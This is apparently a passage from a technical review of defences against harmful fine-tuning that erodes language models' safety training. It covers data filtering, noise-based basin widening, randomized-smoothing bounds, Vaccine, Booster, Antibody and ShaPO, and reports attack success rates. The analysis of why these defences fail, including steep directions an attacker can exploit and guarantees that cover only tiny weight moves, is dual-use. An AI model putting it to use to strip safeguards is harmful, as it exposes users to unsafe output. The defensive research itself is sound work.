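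| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Fine-tuning only on examples with moderate gradients made all three models much safer, and their average task performance was about the same as with all the examples, or better. Using the examples with the smallest gradients made the models safer still but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The method adds 51% to the computation.

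Bach and colleagues argue that the choice of examples matters as well as gradient size, because clipping large gradients lowered Qwen2.5's ASR only to 31.2%. This is weak evidence because they trained with AdamW, whose step size already depends little on gradient size. Their comparison with random selection is stronger evidence. In their experiment on Dolly alone, every selection had the same number of examples and the same training settings, so the updates were probably of similar length. Qwen's ASR after training on examples with moderate gradients was still less than half its ASR with random examples.

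The examples with large gradients were often classification tasks or questions with short answers. An aligned model tends to answer at length, so it assigns a low probability to a one-word answer. The filter may therefore work partly by removing short answers, which could be a problem for a developer who wants them.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports the same bias toward short replies in gradient-based scores, and finds that such examples don't always do more damage. Its method, SQSD, scores each example by direction instead. The researchers first create two reference directions, one by training a model on harmful replies and one by training it to prefer safe replies. For each example, they calculate the weight change u that a single training step would cause, and scale it to length 1 in each matrix. The score is

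Σ (u · v_danger − u · v_safety)

where v_danger and v_safety are the reference directions, also of length 1, and the sum runs over all the matrices that LoRA changes. A high score means that the example moves the model more toward the harmful reference than toward the safe one.

To see how safety fails over time, the researchers tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. The model moved steadily along the danger directions but hardly at all along the safety direction. Over the first 6 units of movement along the danger directions, its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The researchers interpret this as the model leaving a safety basin. A simple precaution, then, would be to measure drift along a known harmful direction during training and stop before safety drops.

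Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* that scoring examples one at a time neglects the overall distribution of the data. A hundred examples that each push the weights slightly in the same harmful direction can do more damage than a few high-scoring examples that push in different directions. The paper instead uses optimal transport, which measures how far apart two distributions are, to bring the training data as a whole closer to safe data and further from harmful data.

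### What if the sensitive directions rotate?

Methods that calculate a direction once, before training, may also end up protecting the wrong one. Springer and colleagues theorize that the directions in which safety is most sensitive can rotate as the weights move.

Suppose that safety has a curvature of 100 along one direction and none along another, and that a method blocks all movement along the first. If the steep direction then turns 10 degrees toward the second, a step of length s along the second causes a safety loss of about 1.5s² instead of zero. An unprotected step along the steep direction would cause a loss of 50s², so a small rotation leaves most of the protection in place. After a turn of 45 degrees, the loss is 25s².

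AsFT's results don't show whether this happens in practice. Its harmful score was still 4.0 after ten epochs on 2,500 examples, which could mean that a fixed direction keeps working. But if the penalty mainly limits the size of the weight change, the model may not have moved far enough for the steep directions to rotate much.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the loss landscape for harmful content keeps its shape whichever fine-tuning method the developer uses. Its method relies on this stability to repair a model after training, using curvature to find weight changes that make harmful replies less likely without hurting performance on the new task. If the shape is this stable, a direction calculated before fine-tuning should stay useful afterwards, though the few steepest directions could turn even while the general shape holds. Measuring how much those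 directions overlap before and after fine-tuning would show whether they do.

A-GEM avoids the problem by recalculating the direction at every step, which requires an extra gradient on safety examples. But it uses only the slope of the safety loss, which is close to zero at the bottom of a basin, so it corrects almost nothing until the model has already started up the side.

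## Can the safe region be widened, and what would that guarantee?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control how other people fine-tune it, so they would have to widen the safe region before release. *LoX* attempts this by pushing a finished model further along part of its alignment direction. Other methods disturb the model at each training step so that it learns to work despite the disturbance. This can widen the basin along random directions, but the one mathematical guarantee that comes with a wide basin only covers moves hundreds of times shorter than a single ordinary training step.

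### Training with noise in the weights

Chen and colleagues propose the Gaussian-augmented optimizer, or GO. Each training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of text, and draw random noise ε with standard deviation σ for every weight.
2. Run the noisy model θ + ε on the batch and calculate its loss.
3. Calculate the gradient of that loss at θ + ε.
4. Go back to θ and apply the gradient there, using a standard optimizer such as Adam.

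The noise is different at every step, so the model can't adapt to one particular draw. Over many steps, training lowers the average loss of the noisy copies. For small noise this average is about

L(θ) + ½σ² Tr(H)

L(θ) is the ordinary loss, and Tr(H) is the sum of its curvatures in all directions. GO therefore favors weights where both the loss and the total curvature are low. It needs only one gradient per step, like ordinary training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older method, needs two, one to find a nearby point with a higher loss and another, calculated at that point, to update the weights.

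GO adds noise of a fixed absolute size, so part of any widening could come from the weights growing larger. Plotting the basin before and after training with GO, with distances measured relative to the size of the weights, would show how much.

### A wide basin with little in it

In their 2025 version, Chen and colleagues used GO to fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B for four epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions and replies, with σ at 0.005 or 0.01. The GO-trained models could still hold a basic conversation under noise that made the original model write incoherent text. The paper gives the variance of this test noise as 0.05. That would be a standard deviation of 0.22, about 15 times as far as their plot extends, so they probably meant a standard deviation of 0.005.

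Basins can reportedly be made five times wider with ease. But the GO-trained models performed about as well as a model trained on UltraFeedback with no pretraining, probably because the noise had already broken the pretrained model. Every gradient came from a copy that could no longer produce coherent text, so training had to rebuild that ability almost from scratch, and the abilities from pretraining were lost.

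A model has a σ-basin if its average score under noise is nearly as good as its score without noise, even if that score is low. A model that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" would have an enormous safety basin but be useless. Anyone who claims to have widened a basin should therefore also report the model's scores without noise.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the noise should be added during pretraining. In the later version of their study, they tested this on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. They pretrained it with noise of σ = 0.01, half the typical size of GPT-2's starting weights (0.02). They then fine-tuned it on Alpaca and compared GO with AdamW, SAM, and continuous dropout, which multiplies a network's internal signals by random factors.

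This experiment is a better test of the idea, but it can only show what happens to the model's general abilities, because the model had no safety training and so had no refusals to lose. The model is also a quarter of the size of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which had no clear basin. Chen and colleagues couldn't try GO on a large model because training a 7B model takes more memory than one 80-gigabyte processor has, even with a batch of one example. The software that spreads training over more memory supported only a few standard optimizers.

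### A guarantee for a noisy model

*Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* presents basin size as a limit on the damage from any fine-tuning, including adversarial fine-tuning. The limit comes from randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers first used to protect image classifiers from altered images.

It applies to a company that never runs the model θ itself. For each request, the company adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to the weights and uses the noisy copy to reply. Let p be the average score of these copies on a safety test, from 0 to 1. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance D in any direction, the new average score is at least

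Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of the area under a bell curve to the left of the point x standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The noisy copies of the old model form a cloud in weight space, and those of the new model form an identical cloud whose center is D away. The clouds differ only along the line between their centers, so the other billions of dimensions can be ignored. The worst possible model with score p would have a flat wall across that line, with perfect safety on the near side and none on the far side. For a share p of the first cloud to be on the safe side, the wall must be Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the center. Moving the cloud by D brings its center D/σ standard deviations closer to the wall, and the share still on the safe side is the value in the formula.

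For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, Chen and colleagues established that p is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The guarantee is then:

| Distance moved, D | Average safety score is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

### How far does the guarantee reach?

The guaranteed score falls to one half at a distance of 0.0038, which is far shorter than the noise itself. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so noise of 0.003 in each has a length of 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or about 260. (The basin radius of 251 used earlier is this same length, calculated with the count rounded down to 7 billion.) The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of dimensions because the worst-case wall lies across a single direction, and the noise along any single direction has a typical size of only σ.

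| Move | Length | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, 2026 version | 0.071 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, 2026 version | 0.25 and 3.14 | 65 and 820 |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, 2025 version | 26.9 | 7,000 |
| To the long-context version | 152 | 40,000 |
| Random noise, σ = 0.003 | 260 | 68,000 |

Of these fine-tuning runs, even the one that moves the model least takes it 18 times the guaranteed distance, where the guaranteed score is practically zero. One step of full fine-tuning with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00002 can move the model by about 1.7, or 450 times the guaranteed distance. Rounding weights of typical size 0.02 to 16 bits, a format developers often publish models in, moves the model by 2 to 3.

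A higher score under noise extends the guarantee only a little. With p = 0.99999, the bound reaches one half at a distance of 0.013 instead of 0.0038. The distance is proportional to σ, so a basin five times as wide would extend it from 0.0038 to 0.019. With p = 0.9, σ would have to be 0.055, almost three times a typical weight, to cover the shortest AdvBench update. It would have to be 21, a thousand times a typical weight, to cover the older measurement of the same update.

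Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning runs fall outside the guaranteed region, but note that the bound is only a lower limit and that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow the worst direction. Yet their figures for the region's size are generous, at 0.1 in the 2025 version and 0.01 in the 2026 version. With σ = 0.003, a guarantee of one half at 0.01 requires p to be at least 0.9996, and confirming that with 99% confidence would take over 10,000 noisy copies with no failures. At 0.1, the basin wall would have to be 33 standard deviations away, which no amount of sampling could confirm.

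The guarantee also covers the average of the noisy copies, whereas a company would prefer to draw noise once and keep that copy. Chen and colleagues extend the result to a single draw by subtracting

Lσ √(2 log(1/δ))

Here δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and L is the fastest rate at which the unsmoothed model's test score can change as its weights move. The paper says that a neural network's gradient can't be bounded, and a pass-or-fail score jumps. L therefore has no finite value, and the extended bound gives no numerical guarantee. However, the paper reports that one draw scored about as well as many in practice.

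The same formula covers changes to the prompt, because replacing a token changes the input to the first layer, as a small change to the embedding weights could. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bound certifies only trivial replacements, such as swapping some punctuation marks or adding or removing the space before a word, so it does not cover jailbreaks, which change the prompt far more.

The guarantee is therefore of no practical use for language models at their current size. But the wall in the proof shows that a model could score 0.9 under noise of length 260 and still fail completely after a move of 0.004 in the wrong direction. So a basin can be wide along random directions even when an optimizer finds sharp drops along the worst direction.

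### Why noise training leaves the steepest directions steep

GO reduces the total curvature, which may depend little on the few steepest directions. In the earlier example, 100 steep directions add 10,000 to the total and 7 billion gentle ones add 70,000. Halving the curvature of the gentle directions would lower the total by 35,000, more than three times as much as flattening the steep ones completely. The average damage from noise would fall from 80,000 to 45,000 units and the basin would become about a third wider, but an attacker who moved the weights along a steep direction would do as much damage as before.

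The noise moves the weights only slightly along any one direction, so training with it creates little pressure to flatten a steep one. At σ = 0.01, a direction with a curvature of 100 adds only 0.005 to the average loss, but fine-tuning that moved the weights by 1 along that direction would add 50.

SAM is better suited to this problem because it deliberately looks for a damaging direction. For a disturbance of length ρ, it penalizes roughly

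ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² λ_max

where g is the gradient and λ_max is the highest curvature. However, it estimates the damaging direction from a single gradient, and it works within a small radius. It also has to be given the right loss. A model can be flat for next-word prediction in general and steep for refusing, which makes up a tiny part of its training text.

### Vaccine and Booster

Two methods from 2024 add disturbances during safety training. Both are for companies that align a model and then fine-tune it on customers' data, which may include harmful examples.

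*Vaccine* (2024) disturbs the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network, and leaves the weights alone. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, give the rule for the output h of each attention module:

h̃ = h + ρ g/‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to h, so the disturbance has length ρ and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The model then learns to refuse from h̃. The idea is that harmful fine-tuning weakens safety by shifting these embeddings, so a model trained to refuse with shifted embeddings should resist it. *Vaccine* reports significantly lower harmful scores after an attack, with little loss of performance on the customer's task. Its listed limitations include extra computation and that the method extends poorly to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

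*Booster* (2024) disturbs the weights. At each step it calculates the gradient g_h of the loss on a batch of harmful replies, takes a trial step of fixed length toward complying, and calculates the gradient again, g̃_h. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with

g_safe + λ (g_h − g̃_h)

where g_safe is the gradient on safety examples. The bracket is approximately the gradient of the amount by which the trial step lowered the harmful loss. If the step took that loss from 5 to 4, Booster moves the weights to where the same step would lower it by less, perhaps only to 4.9.

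This makes harmful training slower at first, but it doesn't limit where the training can end up. The trial step covers only a short distance, and beyond it the loss may be as steep as before. If the attacker uses AdamW, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient, a model trained only on harmful examples would cross the flat area at nearly its usual speed. When most of the data is harmless, the gradients from the harmless examples outweigh the small harmful ones, and the protection should last longer.

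Akram and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with Vaccine, Booster, or both. All three resulting models refused every test request. They then fine-tuned each model for one epoch on 500 harmful examples, with no benign data mixed in.

| Safety training | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both | 20% | 0.315 |

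The moderation score comes from an OpenAI tool that rates text for harmful content. Akram and colleagues read the results as a possible trade-off in which Booster protects refusals and Vaccine makes the remaining replies less harmful. But they acknowledge that they used only ten requests and one run per method. Five refusals out of ten are compatible with a true refusal rate of 19% to 81%, and two out of ten with a rate of 3% to 56%. When they repeated the combined method, it refused 40% of requests instead of 20%. As they varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, the refusal rate stayed between 30% and 40%, with no clear pattern.

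The test also included no model with ordinary safety training for comparison, so it can't show how much either method helped. A single pass through 500 examples removed at least half of the refusals in every model.

### Flattening the loss on harmful replies

In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) define the sharpness of the landscape as the most that the harmful loss can fall within a distance ρ of the current weights. They look for the safest model among those where sharpness is as small as possible. They estimate sharpness with one trial step, as Booster does, and show that Booster is the special case of their method in which λ is constant. Their own λ changes at every step and is just large enough to ensure that sharpness falls.

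The difference matters when the two goals conflict. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the sharpness gradient is (−1, 1). An update with a constant λ of 0.1 follows (0.9, 0.1). Its dot product with the sharpness gradient is −0.8, so it makes the model sharper. If the required decrease corresponds to a dot product of 0.2, the rule in *Antibody* gives λ = 0.6 and an update along (0.4, 0.6), which meets the requirement exactly. Progress on the safety data slows from 1 to 0.4 per unit of step size.

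The harmful loss can stay steep even when a model is very confident in refusing. That loss is −log q, where q is the probability of the harmful reply. Its slope with respect to the score that decides between refusing and complying is −(1 − q), which is close to −1 when q is tiny. The slope of the loss on refusals instead approaches zero as the model becomes sure of refusing. Guo and colleagues measured flatness on refusals, which may help explain why their very flat models were still easy to damage. To flatten the harmful loss, training has to make the score less sensitive to changes in the weights, which is harder than raising the probability of refusing.

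Nguyen and colleagues say that safety training before release is static and may fail against many fine-tuning steps or high learning rates. They also show that when a fifth of the data was harmful, models fine-tuned on larger sets of school mathematics problems became better at mathematics but less safe. *Antibody* therefore supplements flatness with a second stage during fine-tuning, which uses the aligned model's existing safety training to give less weight to examples in each batch that look harmful. The full method reduces the damage in their tests, but the second stage works only if the company runs the fine-tuning, so someone who downloads the model gets only the first stage.

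Hossain and colleagues' tests on open-weight models are closer to that situation. In those tests, even the five models with added defenses became highly compliant under their worst attack.

### Flattening only the weights that matter for safety

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* that flattening a model in every direction wastes effort and can do harm. Their method, ShaPO, disturbs only a small part of the weights when it applies SAM during preference training, in which a model learns to favor the safer of two replies.

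To choose which neurons to disturb, ShaPO trains a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe replies using the activations of the model's last layer. The classifier amounts to a direction in activation space. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds its own fixed pattern to the activations, and ShaPO selects the 1% of neurons whose patterns lie closest to that direction. Disturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, chosen this way, accounted for over 80% of the rise in the worst-case loss.

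In the most direct test, they trained Llama-3-8B with the same preference objective and disturbed different sets of weights. The table shows ASR, as scored by one of their two judges, on prompts like those in training and on four other safety benchmarks.

| Weights disturbed | Familiar prompts | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 28.8% |
| Random selection | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| All | 25.6% | 26.8% |
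| Selected for safety | 27.3% | 26.3% |

On the other benchmarks, disturbing randomly chosen weights made almost no difference, while disturbing the selected ones lowered ASR by 2.5 points, so the choice of weights matters. But disturbing only the selected weights beat disturbing all of them by just half a point with this judge and one point with the second. ShaPO's headline ASRs are far lower, mostly under 3%, but they seem to come from adding ShaPO to a stronger preference objective, Dr.DPO, which already had low ASRs without it.

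Yang and colleagues also derive a safe distance from the curvature. If L is the current loss and τ is the highest acceptable loss, it is about

√(2(τ − L) / λ_max)

The highest measured curvature was 15.0 after ordinary preference training, 9.5 with Dr.DPO and 6.2 with ShaPO. If the gap between τ and L stays the same, the drop from 9.5 to 6.2 makes the safe distance only 1.23 times as long. Making it ten times as long would require a hundredfold drop in curvature.

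The main experiments test unfamiliar prompts and mislabeled training data but not later fine-tuning, so the method's value against an attacker is unknown. An attacker isn't limited to the 1% of neurons the method selects. After training has flattened those, the steepest remaining direction may lie among the other 99%. Searching again for damaging directions after training would show whether it does.

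### Disturbing a model while it learns a new task

*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar disturbance during fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues add a vector, called a probe, to the hidden states at selected layers. An inner step adjusts the probe using pairs of safe and harmful replies to the same requests. An outer step then trains the weights on the customer's task with the probe in place. They reason that a model drifts toward harm because moving in that direction happens to lower the task loss, and they designed the probe to steer training away from harm.

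Their direct evidence for this drift comes from fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca, where they compared the direction that improves the task with the direction that makes harmful replies more likely and refusals less likely. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.3 in many layers and epochs, while for random directions it is near zero. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmless training starts out almost perpendicular to every direction that affects safety, although the harmful direction here isn't necessarily one of the steep directions in that theory.

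Averaged over three models, the share of harmful replies was 32.5% before fine-tuning, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1% with the probe. When a quarter of the training data was harmful, Llama 2's share fell from 30.9% to 29.1% with the probe, but rose to between 32.2% and 39.4% with the other defenses. Wu and colleagues also attacked the finished models with further harmful fine-tuning, and those trained with the probe resisted better. So a disturbance during one round of training may give some protection in the next. The method takes more computation per step than ordinary fine-tuning, and an attacker would have no reason to use it.

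### Can a region be too wide to learn in?

A model whose behavior didn't change at all within some distance of its weights couldn't learn anything within that distance either. The smoothing bound makes this precise, because it limits improvement as well as damage. If the noisy copies start with an average score of q on a new task, then after a move of length D their score is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + D/σ)

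At the distance where a safety score of 0.9 could fall to 0.5, a task score of 0.1 could rise to at most 0.5, and a task score of 0.01 to at most 0.15.

These numbers contradict Chen and colleagues' claim that as long as a model does better on its old tasks than on a new one, the most it can lose on the old tasks is less than the most it can gain on the new one. With an old score of 0.9 and a new one of 0.01, the largest possible loss is 0.40 and the largest possible gain is 0.14. Smoothing therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and forgetting, and a skill the model almost entirely lacks is the hardest to gain.

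Chen and colleagues also argue that a large enough model could learn all it needs inside a small region, since what a network can express depends more on its number of weights than on their size. The theorems they cite don't establish this. One covers networks whose weights can take any value. The other gives an upper limit on how flexible a small network with bounded weights can be, so it can't show that such a network is flexible enough.

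In practice, the bound is so loose that it may not slow learning. Chen and colleagues report that training with GO didn't slow their GPT-2 model's learning on new tasks. That is encouraging, but Alpaca mostly teaches a model to present what it already knows as answers to instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which needed long further training, is seven times the basin's radius away from the ordinary Qwen model, so a developer with a similar goal would probably have to leave even a much wider basin.

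Flattening only the harmful loss, which is the aim of Booster and *Antibody*, should interfere less with learning useful tasks. If a useful gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with a single harmful direction, blocking that direction leaves 95% of the gradient's length, so the task would take only slightly longer to learn. Learning slows further as more of the directions the task uses are blocked. If the blocked directions held half of the gradient's squared length, 71% of its length would remain, and if they held 90%, only 32% would. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the largest alignment patterns also carried much of what a model learned from mathematics training, so some tasks could become much slower to learn.
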